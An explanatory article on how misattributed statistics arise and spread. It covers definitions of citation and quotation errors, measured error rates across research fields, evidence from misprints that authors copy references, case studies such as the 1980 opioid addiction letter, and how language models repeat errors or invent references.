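# How misattributed statistics spread through AI discourse and into model training data

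## What counts as a misattributed statistic

A misattributed statistic is a number credited to a source that does not support it as stated. The source may give a different number, give the same number for something else, or not cover the subject at all. Writing about artificial intelligence (AI) relies heavily on figures, such as the electricity a chatbot uses or the odds researchers put on a catastrophe, and most readers get them second or third hand. The problem is much older than AI. Medical researchers have been checking samples of journal references against the cited works since the 1980s, and they supplied most of the vocabulary for describing these errors.

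### When a source supports a number

Two people checking whether a source supports a claim need to use the same test. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed one for machine-written text, and it works just as well on text by people. A cited passage P supports a sentence s, read relative to a particular time, if an ordinary listener would agree that "According to P, s", with whatever level of confidence the checkers have chosen. In the paper's example, P gives George Harrison's date of birth (February 1943) and the release date of his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music* (November 1968). The sentence "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released" passes, even though the reader has to work out his age from the two dates. "He was 25 years old" can't be tested until someone specifies who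 "he" is and when he was 25.

A source can support a number that it does not contain. It can also contain the exact number cited without supporting the claim, because the number belongs to a different claim. This second case matters more for statistics. A numerical claim is correctly attributed only if it keeps the same quantity, population, conditions, date and strength as the claim in the source.

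The quantity is what the number counts. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, pooled 28 studies and estimated that 25.4% of references had an error in the claim attached to them. Sarol, Ming and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications*, restated this as 25.4% of medical articles containing such an error. The percentage stayed the same, but the denominator changed from references to articles. An article usually has dozens of references, so if a quarter of references are faulty, nearly every article should contain a faulty one. Sarol, Ming and colleagues were studying this kind of error, which suggests that it is easy to make.

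When a citing paper changes the population a claim covers, it often does so by dropping one word. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, describes a paper that claimed retinol levels in the blood had no association with later cancer. The cited study had looked only at breast cancer.

Conditions are the circumstances under which the number holds, such as how a test was run or what survey respondents were asked. In another example from Rashkin and colleagues, the three *Lord of the Rings* films run for 558 minutes in total. That figure is for the theatrical editions, and the extended editions have a different total. The date matters in a similar way. A passage recording George Harrison's death in November 2001 supports the sentence "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" if the sentence was written in 2021, but not if it was written in 2010.

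Strength is how much a source claims. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) quotes a paper that used three focus groups and called this "a number recommended in recently published studies". The study it cited had only counted the focus groups in each of 220 papers, finding a range of 1 to 96 and a median of 5. Its authors later protested that "in no part of our study did we recommend specific sample sizes", and found that about half of 205 articles citing the study had turned its description into advice.

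A single claim can fail on several of these at once. In another case that Liu and colleagues reproduce, a paper on HIV treatment says that recent reviews show 32% of patients lost to follow-up before treatment began. The cited passage gives 23%, and that figure covers early deaths as well as patients lost to follow-up.

A dropped condition is a qualification that the source includes and the later claim leaves out. It may concern the population, the wording of a question, the test set-up or the date; in Mogull's example it is the word "breast". Most omissions do no harm, but a dropped condition makes a statistic misattributed when the later claim goes beyond the source. Writers can also add a restriction that the source lacks, for instance by turning a finding about all users into one about young users. Liu and colleagues call this "over-specific" and put it in a separate category.

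### Citation errors and quotation errors

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) follows an established distinction between two kinds of reference error. One is a citation error, a technical fault such as a misspelled author or a wrong page, which doesn't affect the claim itself. *Dealing with Misquotations Constructively* (Millares-Martin, 2019) examined 30 papers and books that cited a short 1976 piece by the physician David Sackett, and all 30 dated it 1977. The wrong year makes the piece harder to find, but a patient reader can still find it.

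A quotation error is a claim that misrepresents the source it cites. In this literature, a "quotation" is any statement with a reference attached, whether or not it uses the source's words. A misattributed statistic that cites a real work is therefore a quotation error.

Misquotations and citation errors are easy to confuse. De Lacey, Record and Wade published the first well-known count of both in 1985, covering six medical journals. Jergas and Baethge correctly give its rate of misquotation as 15%, but Millares-Martin gives 24%, which was the rate of citation errors.

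A quotation error is major if the source does not support the claim at all, and minor if details are wrong but the claim more or less stands. Baethge and Jergas repeat an example of each from De Lacey's team. In the minor error, a paper referred to "42 patients" when the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. In the major error, the writers stated that "immediate memory span is intact" in Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder that usually follows alcohol abuse, but the sources they cited did not mention the syndrome.

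Mogull subdivides major errors by whether the source fails to support the claim, is unrelated to it, or contradicts it. In one example of contradiction, a paper claimed that its human subjects' average blood lead levels were below those usually associated with kidney failure. It cited a study of rats whose kidney damage had persisted after their blood lead returned to normal.

The grade depends on how much the meaning changes, and the type of mistake is a poor guide to that. Swapping abscesses for patients and swapping references for articles both change the quantity being measured. The first shifts the count by two people, but the second turns a claim about a quarter of references into one that implies three quarters of articles have no errors.

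Checkers also often disagree about minor errors. Only one of the studies that Jergas and Baethge collected measured agreement separately for major and minor errors. Its raters reached a kappa of 0.26 for minor errors, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Any count that includes minor errors therefore depends a good deal on who does the counting.

### Secondary quotations and factoids

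A secondary quotation cites a text that only repeats a finding, instead of the text that originally reported it. For example, a writer might cite a review article for a 20% drop in infections that the review attributes to an earlier trial.

Researchers disagree about whether citing a secondary source for a statistic is an error. Mogull separates it from errors of content because the number may be correct. Sarol and colleagues list it as a minor error, but they grouped it with accurate citations when they trained software to spot bad ones. Baethge and Jergas count it in their error total, partly because readers do not find the claim in its original form and partly because the people who did the work lose the credit. They add that secondary quotations have high error rates of their own.

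Whether a citation passes the "according to" test depends on its wording. "According to the review, infections fell by 20%" passes, but "The review found that infections fell by 20%" fails because the review only repeated a trial's result. Even the wording that passes has a drawback for statistics, because the review may have omitted the trial's conditions, which are in the trial's own report.

A factoid is an unsupported or false statement that people accept as fact because it is repeated. The novelist Norman Mailer coined the word in 1973, though many people now use it to mean a small piece of true trivia. "Mythical number" and "zombie statistic" mean much the same as Mailer's sense, but apply only to numbers. A reader can usually tell whether a statistic is misattributed by comparing the claim with the cited source, but whether it is a factoid depends on how other people treat it. A wrong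 number in a paper that nobody reads is misattributed without being a factoid, and a factoid may circulate with no source to check.

### Misattributed and false are different properties

The "according to" test does not establish whether the claim is true. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoid judging factuality and leave the quality of the source to other methods. A number can therefore be misattributed, false, both or neither.

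Suppose that in March 2024 an institute asked a representative sample of British accountants whether they had used a chatbot at work in the past month. Forty percent said yes, which matched the true share in the profession. Suppose also that a consulting firm had meanwhile published an estimate of 70% without surveying anyone, and that by 2026 the true share had risen to 65%.

| Claim | Credited to | Supported? | True? |
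|---|---|---|---|
| In March 2024, 40% of British accountants had used a chatbot at work in the past month | the institute | yes | yes |
| The same sentence | the national statistics office, which never asked | no | yes |
| In March 2024, 70% of them had done so | the consulting firm | yes | no |
| 40% of them have done so in the past month (written in 2026) | the institute | no | no |
| In March 2024, 40% of them relied on chatbots | the institute | no | unknown |

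If a number is true but credited to the wrong source, only the reference needs correcting. A similar case involved the Sackett paper, which a lecturer had cited for the claim that a doctor's year of graduation affects how the doctor manages high blood pressure. Millares-Martin found nothing about graduation in the paper. However, a 1984 paper from the same research group did report a correlation of −0.55 between years since graduation and knowledge of high blood pressure. This doesn't fully match the lecturer's claim, which was about how doctors manage the condition.

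De Lacey's Korsakoff example may also be a largely true claim with useless references. The review *Disorders of memory* describes recall over a few seconds as intact in the syndrome. "Intact" is perhaps a little strong, because in *What Did I Tell This Sad Person?*, an experiment with 25 patients and 28 healthy people, the patients could repeat 5.56 digits on average and the healthy people 6.29.

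A bad estimate that is quoted accurately is harder to catch, because checking the source only confirms the quotation. In *Telling the Truth About Damned Lies and Statistics* (2001), the sociologist Joel Best describes an extreme case in a student's dissertation proposal, which cited a journal for the claim that the number of American children "gunned down" had doubled every year since 1950. Best first suspected a copying error, but the journal's 1995 volume contained the identical sentence. The statistic was impossible, because even if only one child had been killed in 1950, 45 doublings would bring the figure for 1995 to about 35 trillion.

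The institute's page has not changed in the case of the outdated figure. The writer reported a 2024 result in the present tense, and restoring "in March 2024" fully corrects the sentence. If the share were still 40%, the undated claim would be true, but the old survey would not prove it.

The last row gives a survey result without its question, which was whether respondents had used a chatbot that month. An accountant who used one once, to write a birthday poem for a colleague, would have answered yes. Perhaps 40% did rely on chatbots, but the survey did not measure reliance.

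### Language models and the references they write

A language model is a computer program trained to predict the next piece of a text from the text before it. It writes by doing this repeatedly. Its pretraining corpus is the large body of text, mostly from the web, on which developers first train it, and that text includes statistics that people have misattributed. Baethge and Jergas raise the possibility that AI will simply pass on the quotation errors in the written record.

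Many current systems can also search the web. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) distinguishes models that make one query with built-in search from deep research agents, which search in many steps and write a long report with references. The two agents in the study gave about 41 and 113 links per question, compared with 3 to 24 for the simpler systems.

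An invented reference is a reference to a work that does not exist. Many papers call it a hallucinated, ghost or phantom citation; "phantom" is the term in the subtitle of *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026). Academic references follow rigid templates, and *GhostCite* (2026) points out that a text-predicting model can reproduce the template without a real work to cite. People also invented references before language models did, on a smaller scale. For example, someone made up a reference to illustrate the publisher Elsevier's citation format, and it received nearly 400 citations, according to *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019).

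*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes invented references from references to real papers with corrupted details, which are citation errors. The two can be hard to tell apart because invented references often combine real authors with a fictitious title. The distinction depends on whether the reference is a damaged description of a real work.

Because a dead link proves little by itself, Rao and colleagues check whether the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, has a copy of the page. If it does, the page once existed and the link is stale. If it doesn't, they classify the link as hallucinated, though the archive has missed some real pages.

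An unsupported citation is a reference in an AI-written report to a real work that does not support the sentence it is attached to. It is the AI counterpart of the quotation error. Checking that the work exists and the link opens is not enough to find one, so someone has to read the source and compare it with the sentence.

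## How often papers misstate the sources they cite

Since De Lacey's team published its count in 1985, medical researchers have repeated the exercise dozens of times in much the same way. They choose a few journals, usually in their own specialty, and draw references at random from recent issues. For each reference, they find the sentence that cites it and read enough of the cited work to decide whether it supports that sentence. Ideally, two people judge every case separately and settle disagreements by discussion. The researchers report what share of the sentences were unsupported, how many of these errors were major and, in the more careful papers, how well the two raters agreed.

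Of the 28 studies that Jergas and Baethge pooled in 2015, 25 selected references by some kind of random method, but only 15 used two or more independent raters. The samples are also small, because checking is slow. The median study in Baethge and Jergas's 2025 review covered 235 citations. Aaron Cumberledge, who teaches science writing in South Korea and has run two such studies, told Times Higher Education about a claim whose only reference was an old edition of a 1,000-page medical textbook. He and his co-author eventually found the support for it.

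### One medical quotation in six

The 2025 review combines 46 studies from 14 countries, covering about 32,000 quotations. Baethge and Jergas estimate that 16.9% of quotations are wrong, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of averages reasonably compatible with the data) of 14.1% to 20.0%. They put major errors at 8.0% of quotations, minor errors at 7.8% and secondary quotations at 5.3%. These figures add up to more than 16.9% because each is an average over a different set of studies, and many researchers count secondary quotations as minor errors.

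Few of the mistakes are in passing remarks. In an earlier study that the review cites, Baethge rated 21% of wrong quotations as highly important to the citing paper's message, 74% as moderately important, and 5% as negligible.

The rate shows no sign of having improved since the 1980s. Baethge and Jergas compared each study's error rate with the years its quotations came from, and the line they fitted was almost flat. They could have missed a slow change, though, because the confidence interval allows for a fall from 17% to about 13% over a decade or a rise to about 20%.

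Journals with a higher impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles, had somewhat fewer errors. But the correlation was only −0.25, which leaves more than 90% of the variation unexplained. Surgical and non-surgical fields had similar total error rates, and most studies that looked for a link between errors and the length of the reference list found none.

### Why the estimate used to be 25%

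In 2015 the same two researchers estimated the error rate at 25.4%. The two estimates differ mostly because they use different denominators.

Researchers usually sample from a paper's reference list, but a paper may cite one reference several times for different claims. Mogull mentions an extreme case in which a single reference was cited for 13 statements. Suppose a paper cites its 100 references for a total of 156 statements and gets 25 of them wrong. Dividing the errors by the references gives 25%, and dividing them by the statements gives 16%. Only the second is a true percentage, because the errors are a subset of the statements, not of the references.

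The 2015 estimate was calculated mainly by dividing the number of errors by the number of references. For the 2025 review, Baethge and Jergas divided by the number of quotations instead. Twenty-two of the 46 studies had not reported how many quotations they covered, so the reviewers assumed 1.56 quotations per reference, the average in the studies that had counted both. When they applied this method to the original 28 studies, they got 17.0%. The drop from 25.4% in the 2015 estimate to 16.9% in the 2025 review is therefore no evidence that authors have become more careful. Liu and colleagues still gave the older figure as the medical error rate in November 2026.

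Mogull had already made the same correction in 2017, using 15 studies of original research articles. The articles contained 0.241 errors per reference, which earlier reviewers would have reported as 24%. Mogull divided this by an estimated 1.66 quotations per reference to get an error rate of 14.5%, with a confidence interval of 10.5% to 18.6%. This is a little lower than the 2025 estimate, partly because Mogull excluded secondary quotations and reported them separately, at 10.4%. Almost two thirds of the remaining errors were major.

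The correction may lower the error rate too much. In the 2025 review, the 24 studies that needed no estimated denominator had an average error rate of 21.5%, compared with 12.7% for the 22 that did. The counts Mogull tabulates show a similar gap, with a combined error rate of 22.5% for the four studies that reported both quotations and references and 11.5% for the ten that reported only references.

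One likely reason is that when an article cited a reference more than once, several teams recorded only the worst error. Multiplying the number of references by 1.56 then adds the extra quotations to the denominator but leaves any further errors out of the numerator, so the rate comes out too low. Baethge and Jergas think their figures are more likely to be underestimates than overestimates. An average somewhat above 20% would fit the data about as well as 17%.

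### What the average hides

An average can have a narrow confidence interval even when the studies behind it differ greatly. Baethge and Jergas therefore also report a 95% prediction interval, the range in which the error rate of another, similar study of medical articles would probably fall. It runs from 5% to 46% of quotations.

For this reason, 17% can't be used as the error rate of any particular field. Comparisons between fields are also unreliable when each field has only one or two studies. In Mogull's recalculation, the rates ranged from 4.1% in psychiatry to 34.2% in orthopaedics, but a second orthopaedic study, on articles from about a year later, found a rate of 17.9%. The two studies covered partly different journals. For the two journals they had in common, the American and British editions of the *Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*, their results nearly matched: 22.8% and 20.0%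 for the American edition, and 15.8% and 16.2% for the British. Much of the apparent difference between fields could therefore come from the choice of journals.

All 46 studies are also of medical writing, so even the wide prediction interval applies only to another study in that field, not to one in physics or computer science.

### Psychology, general science and other fields

The largest study of miscitation in psychology found a similar total. Cobb, Crumly and colleagues (2024), in *The problem of miscitation in psychological science*, compared 3,347 claims in 89 articles from eight leading journals with the findings they cited. They judged that 81.2% of the claims were accurate, 9.3% left out an important nuance, and 9.5% completely mischaracterised the earlier research.

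The middle category consists largely of claims that leave out a condition in the source. *Additional Examples of Citation Coding Procedures Taken from Target Articles*, the study's supplement, includes a claim that joint replacement is a risk factor for chronic opioid use. The cited study followed patients after knee replacements. More than a third of those who took opioids before surgery were still taking them after six months, but few of the others became long-term users. The claim left out prior opioid use, the condition that mattered most to a patient deciding whether to have the operation.

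Smith and Cumberledge (2020), in *Quotation Errors in General Science Journals*, reported a higher error rate, 25%, in a random sample of 250 citations from prestigious science journals (*Nature*, *Science*, *Nature Communications*, *Science Advances* and *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*). According to Times Higher Education, about half of the errors were statements that no outside source could have substantiated. For example, some authors wrote that their methods were the same as those of another paper, and the raters could not tell whether this was true. Such a reference is unhelpful, but it does not misreport a finding. Without this category, the rate falls to about 12%, with 8.5% of citations lacking support and 3.6% containing a minor error.

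Cumberledge, Smith and a third researcher later examined citations in five leading history journals and found that 24.27% did not support the claims they were attached to, as The College Fix reported in *Nearly 1 in 4 history journal citations are inaccurate*.

Ecologists have found different error rates depending on which citations they sampled. In *Incorrect Citations Give Unfair Credit to Review Authors in Ecology Journals*, Teixeira, Thomaz and colleagues (2013) looked only at citations of review papers. They judged 22% inaccurate and found that a further 15% credited the review authors with other people's ideas. According to *MyCites*, a proposal for marking inaccurate citations, Todd and colleagues checked 306 ecology citations and found that 7.2% had no support in the cited source. Another 11.1% relied on one interpretation of a source that could also be read in other ways, including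 the opposite.

These numbers are hard to compare because each team wrote its own rules. Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield (2025), in *How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?*, avoided this problem by asking researchers in every discipline the same questions. They took citations from open-access journals and asked each cited article's corresponding author, by email, to judge one citation of their own work. Of the 2,648 who replied, 16.6% disagreed that the citation was appropriate. The rate ranged from 13.1% in the physical and environmental sciences to 20.4% in engineering and technology, but differences of this size could easily have arisen by chance. Wakeling and colleagues suggest that the results of earlier studies may have varied because their methods did. This is plausible, but about 80% of the respondents worked in the health or life sciences, so the survey would have missed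 a moderate difference in a field with fewer respondents.

### Artificial intelligence has no comparable audit

Nobody appears to have published a study of AI research in which raters open the sources cited in a random sample of papers and count how many support the claims. The large audits in computing check whether references are real or accurately recorded, so a paper could pass them while misrepresenting every source it cites. *GhostCite* examined 56,381 papers in AI and computer security to see whether the cited works existed. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2026) started from 113,588 references in computing education and looked for wrong bibliographic details and invented works.

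Liu and colleagues compared claims with the sources they cite, mostly in research on language processing, to build test material for software. About 65% of the 1,453 citations in their dataset are wrong, but annotators created most of these errors deliberately by altering correct citations, so that share is not an error rate for the field.

The most closely related evidence is limited. Denny and colleagues mention an earlier analysis in which Simon and others found that computing education papers did not always accurately represent the conclusions of the papers they cited. The 20.4% figure for engineering and technology in the survey by Wakeling and colleagues comes from 98 respondents, so it reflects the opinions of about 20 people.

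Much of what people read about AI is in company reports, policy papers and news articles, and even less is known about how accurately these cite their sources. Baethge and Jergas excluded studies of quotations on the web and found that researchers had rarely examined reviews, editorials or reports published outside journals. In psychology, however, Marcus and colleagues checked citations in the briefs that the American Psychological Association submits to inform courts about research. The commentary *Why citation accuracy matters in psychological science* (2025) reports that 7% of the citations completely misrepresented the research and another 20% omitted key qualifiers. The briefs contained slightly fewer outright misrepresentations than the journal articles that Cobb and colleagues examined, but about twice as many omissions. Different raters judged the two sets, so the contrast is only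 suggestive, but it would make sense for writers to drop qualifiers when they address non-specialists.

### Are the raters too strict?

People who check references may be too quick to see errors. Cumberledge concedes that some readers will find his checks "overly fastidious". Baethge and Jergas acknowledge that there is no gold standard and that judging a quotation always involves some personal opinion. But they say the comparison is often straightforward in practice, and that most teams had clear definitions and two independent raters. Agreement between raters was good, with an average kappa of 0.73 in the seven studies that reported one. Baethge and Jergas also point out that many raters stopped at the first error in a quotation, and that no study counted claims that needed a reference but lacked one.

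In their own earlier study, the researchers used fairly lenient rules. If an article stated that psychiatrists had long debated some question, the researchers accepted references that were only examples of the debate, although strictly the statement needs a source on the debate's history.

The agreement figures are weaker support than they appear to be. Only seven of the 46 studies reported them, and other raters have agreed much less. For the biomedical dataset that Sarol and colleagues built, a Peer Review Congress abstract reports a kappa of 0.31 for agreement on whether citations were accurate. Even perfect agreement between two raters wouldn't rule out that both were too strict.

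One example in the supplement to Cobb and colleagues' study is open to this criticism. An article claimed that research consistently links community connectedness with less depression and anxiety. The coders marked the claim as contradicting its source, where connectedness did not predict either condition. But the passage they quote describes an analysis that controlled for support from family and friends. Connectedness could still correlate with better mental health without that control, and the article claimed only a link. "Consistently" was too strong for a single study, but a different coder might reasonably have chosen the milder grade.

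The survey by Wakeling and colleagues is a better test, because the people who wrote the cited articles judged the citations. Their figure of 16.6% is almost the same as the medical estimate. The respondents do not seem to have been overly sensitive, since 43.7% of those who thought the citing paper oversimplified their work still considered the citation appropriate. The survey's weakness is its low response rate. The team sent 127,928 invitations, many of which ended up in spam filters, and only about 2% of recipients answered. People with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. Wakeling and colleagues also describe a biomedical project that found an error rate of only 9.2%. Its members checked 7,438 citations of 27 of their own highly cited papers and consulted the first authors about doubtful cases.

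Strictness probably affects the minor errors most. Estimates of quotations with no real support vary less, at 8.0% in medicine, 9.5% in psychology and 8.5% in the general science journals. In the survey, 6.5% of authors said that their article was unrelated to the statement citing it and 1.6% said that it contradicted the statement, a total of 8.1%. The categories are not identical, and the prediction interval for major errors in medicine alone is 2% to 26%, so the similarity is partly luck. Still, these estimates suggest that even if every minor error is ignored, roughly one quotation in twelve is not supported by its source.

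### A text with 40 quotations

Suppose a report contains 40 quotations and each has a 16.9% chance of being wrong. The expected number of errors is 40 × 0.169, or about 7, and the chance of having none is (1 − 0.169)^40, or about 0.06%. If each quotation has an 8% chance of containing a major error, the expected number of major errors is about 3, and the chance of having none is 0.92^40, or about 3.6%.

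Multiplying the probabilities in this way assumes that the quotations are independent, so that an error in one doesn't change the chance of an error in the next. This is unrealistic, because a writer who works from abstracts will make the same kind of mistake throughout a paper, and one who has misread a source may cite it four times. Errors therefore cluster in some texts, while others have fairly few.

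Clustering does not change the average of 7 errors per report, but it can greatly increase the chance that a report has none. Suppose half of all reports come from careful writers with an error rate of 5%, and half from careless ones with a rate of 28.8%. The average rate is still 16.9%. A careful writer has a 13% chance of getting all 40 quotations right and a careless one has almost no chance, so about 6% of all reports are free of errors, compared with 0.06% if errors were independent. Nobody has measured how strongly errors cluster, so the 0.06% should not be taken literally.

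Even with clustering, a share of citations is not the same as a share of papers. Sarol and colleagues confused the two when they restated the 25.4% as a share of papers. Information for Practice's *'Lazy' authors?* (2025), a repost of a *Science* news item about the survey of cited authors, has the same mistake in its headline, which gives one in six as the share of scientific papers that mischaracterise work they cite. The survey had asked each author about a single citation.

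## How a claim is copied without being checked

When a writer misreads a source, the error can be repeated hundreds of times if later writers copy the claim without opening the source. Few of them mention doing this, so researchers have had to infer it, mostly from mistakes that several texts share.

### Misprints as tracers

If two papers give the same wrong page number for a source, one of them probably copied the reference from the other, or both copied it from a third. Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Read before you cite!* (2002), used such misprints to estimate how many authors had consulted the works they cited. Their main example was a 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless. By late 2002 it had 4,301 citations, and 196 of these had a misprint in the volume, page number or year. But there were only 45 different misprints, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

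The simplest estimate assumes that the 45 authors who each introduced a new misprint took the details from the original paper. The other 151 must have copied, since they repeated a misprint that already existed. The share who consulted the original is then D/T, the number of distinct misprints divided by the total number, or 45/196 = 0.23.

This assumption is too generous, because someone who copies a reference can also mistype it. But a second argument gives the same figure without it. Later authors copied each distinct misprint an average of 151/45, or about 3.4, times. They did not know which references contained misprints, so they should have copied the correct ones just as often. Each reference taken from the original therefore has about 3.4 copies on average, including copies of copies, so references taken from the original make up 1/(1 + 3.4), or 0.23, of the total.

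Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011), in *Theory of citing*, set out the full model. Each new author comes across the reference in a random paper that already cites the work. With probability R, the author takes the details from the original, and with probability 1 − R copies them from the paper at hand. In either case, the author introduces a new misprint with probability M. After N citations, the expected number of distinct misprints is D = N × M. The total, T, also includes the copied misprints and settles at N × M / (R + M − R × M). Eliminating M gives

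R = (D/T) × (N − T)/(N − D),

which is 0.22 for the Kosterlitz–Thouless paper. Allowing for the time that misprints need to spread lowers it to 0.17.

For the twelve physics papers in the study, the formula gave values of R from 0.11 to 0.58, which is consistent with chance variation around a common value of 0.2. When Simkin and Roychowdhury assumed that all twelve papers had the same R, they used simulations to estimate it at 0.18, with a 95% probability that it was below 0.34. They conclude that authors copy about 70–90% of scientific citations from other papers' reference lists.

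The abstract of their first paper went further, stating that only about 20% of citers read the original. The misprints are evidence only of where the reference details came from, and a physicist who read the paper years ago may still take the page number from a colleague's reference list. Simkin and Roychowdhury reply that before the internet, copying a reference was hardly less work than typing it from the original, and that anyone who used a misprinted reference to look up the paper would probably have noticed the mistake. This is a fair answer for authors who were meeting the paper for the first time, but not for those who already had a copy. The study can also overcount readers, because it treats anyone who took the details from a trusted database as having read the paper. *Stochastic modeling of citation slips* describes the result more cautiously, as the fraction of citations that authors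 copied.

Other objections change the numbers less. Some misprints are easy to make, so two authors may make the same one independently, but a misprint would need a probability of about 0.4 to appear 78 times out of 196 this way. Some authors repeated their own misprints in later papers, and correcting for this raises the first estimate from 23% to 29%. The citation database also added some errors. When Simkin and Roychowdhury compared 88 misprinted entries with the articles themselves, 16 of the references were correct in the articles.

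A single bad record in a widely used index would be a more serious problem. All 30 works that Millares-Martin checked gave the same wrong year for Sackett's 1976 piece, so D/T is 1/30. If an index had the wrong year, all 30 authors could have read the piece and still copied the mistake from the index.

The estimate also applies only to famous papers, since citations to other papers contain too few misprints to count. In the model, about four of the first ten authors to cite a paper have consulted it, because early citers have few reference lists to copy from.

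A wrong page number does not change the claim, but authors copy wording in the same way. *Theory of citing* describes Hoerman and Nowicke's study of a passage by the philosopher Ortega y Gasset, which Cole and Cole had quoted with three distortions. Seven later papers both cited Cole and Cole and quoted the passage, and six of them repeated all three distortions.

### What a chain of texts loses

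Most writers paraphrase, which makes copying harder to detect and can change the claim. Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens (2025), in *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation*, measured such changes in 13 million pairs of sentences. In each pair, one sentence reports a finding and ends with a single reference, and the other comes from the cited paper. A computer model scored how closely the information in the two sentences agrees, from 1 (completely different) to 5 (the same). Writers usually cite a whole paper rather than a specific sentence, so the team compared each citing sentence with all the results and conclusions in the cited paper and kept the highest score. Most scores were around 3.5, halfway between "somewhat similar" and "mostly the same".

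To see whether intermediaries make a difference, Chen and colleagues found about 50,000 pairs of papers that cite the same claim from the same original, matched by field and year of publication. In each pair, one paper cites only the original, while the other also cites an intermediary, a third paper that had already cited the original. Papers that cited an intermediary scored 0.06 points lower on average, and their scores tended to be lower when the intermediary's own score was low. The researchers call this the "telephone effect", after the game in which players whisper a message from one to the next.

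A difference of 0.06 on a five-point scale is larger than it sounds because the scores vary little. In the team's regression on all 13 million pairs, scores typically differed from their predicted values by about 0.26, so the effect is roughly a quarter of the ordinary spread. It is also more than three times the 0.017 advantage that authors had when they cited their own earlier work.

It is less certain that the intermediary caused the difference. Authors chose what to cite, and those who cited an intermediary may have been writing broader summaries, in which they would paraphrase more loosely anyway. Citing a paper also doesn't prove that an author read it. The two scores may also correlate because some findings are hard to put into one sentence, so everyone who cites them scores badly. Chen and colleagues themselves warn that a low score is not the same as a miscitation. A sentence may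 score low because it generalises or combines several findings, and the average doesn't measure how many conditions were left out.

Small losses add up quickly when a claim is repeatedly copied. Suppose that a qualifier such as "in hospital patients" has a 0.8 chance of surviving each retelling, and that every writer works only from the previous text. After five retellings, the chance that the qualifier remains is 0.8^5, or about a third. If the statistic has three such qualifiers, and each survives or is lost independently, the chance that all three remain is 0.8^15, or 3.5%. A writer who has seen only the shortened version cannot tell that anything is missing.

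Even occasional checking helps preserve qualifiers. If one writer in five goes back to the original, which is close to Simkin and Roychowdhury's estimate, the chance that a single qualifier is present after five steps is 50%, compared with 33% if nobody checks. As the chain gets longer, that chance falls from 50% but levels off at 44%.

### Five sentences about addiction

The best-known medical claim to be repeated without its original condition comes from a letter that Jane Porter and Hershel Jick of Boston University published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in January 1980. Their records covered 39,946 hospital patients, 11,882 of whom had received at least one narcotic. Among patients with no history of addiction, they found four reasonably well documented cases of addiction, only one of them major. They concluded that addiction is rare "in medical patients with no history of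 addiction". They did not follow the patients after discharge and had no data on people who take opioids at home for months.

"Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics" was a five-sentence letter. Its title already left out that the patients were in hospital and had no history of addiction.

*A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (Leung, Macdonald and colleagues, 2017) found 608 citations of the 1980 letter up to March 2017. Two reviewers independently assessed each one. Of the citing articles, 439 (72.2%) used the letter as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 491 (80.8%) did not mention that the letter's patients were in hospital. At least 322 articles (53%) must have done both. Eleven other letters that the journal printed around the same time had a median of 11 citations.

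Some authors also strengthened the claim. CBS News quotes one who wrote that pain patients with no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction". Journalists made the evidence sound more substantial than it was. *Scientific American* called the letter an "extensive study" in 1990, and *Time* called it a "landmark study" in 2001.

Until the journal put its full archive online in 2010, anyone who wanted to read the letter had to find the printed issue. Many who cited it may never have seen it. If they copied the reference from another paper, they would usually have copied the title too, and the title seemed to confirm their claim.

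Citations rose sharply after OxyContin, a long-acting opioid, came onto the market in 1995. Its manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, trained sales representatives to say that the risk of addiction was below 1%, citing the letter. In 2007 the company and three executives pleaded guilty to charges of misleading regulators, doctors and patients about the risk. Leung and colleagues believe that the citations contributed to the opioid crisis by making doctors less worried about addiction. This is plausible, but their citation counts cannot show it, because the marketing could have increased both prescriptions and citations.

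### How a network turns a guess into a fact

Porter and Jick at least had data for a narrower claim. Citations can also make a claim look settled when the evidence conflicts. The neurologist Steven Greenberg studied such a case in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009). Many researchers believed that in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, the patients' muscle fibres produce β-amyloid, the protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that it damages the fibres. Greenberg collected every statement of this belief in the English-language papers indexed in PubMed, a medical database, and mapped the network of 675 citations among 242 papers.

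Ten of the papers were central to the dispute because they reported data on β-amyloid or related molecules in patients' muscle. Four, all from one laboratory, supported the belief, and the other six weakened or contradicted it. In three of those six, independent laboratories examined a total of 35 patients and found no affected fibres in 28 of them and at most five in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. The four supportive papers nevertheless received 94% of the 214 citations to these data. According to Greenberg, nobody refuted the six critical papers, and later authors ignored them.

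Review articles then multiplied the support without adding data. Greenberg counted citation paths, the chains of citations that lead from one paper to another. If a review cites four studies and ten later papers cite the review, there are 40 paths from the later papers to the studies, but still only four studies. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636, while supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. The critical view had 28 paths. About 63% of all paths ran through a single review, and 95% ran through four reviews by the same research group.

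Some claims also became more certain as later papers cited them. In one of the original papers, researchers suggested that deposits of β-amyloid "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited this as support for the unqualified statement that the deposits come before other damage. Greenberg found 27 papers that presented this claim as a hypothesis, a likelihood or a fact. Nine of their 37 supporting citations were to papers that did not discuss the order of events.

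The belief also helped people win grants. Greenberg used a freedom of information request to get nine funded grant proposals that discussed it, and eight of them ignored the data against it or cited papers for claims those papers did not establish.

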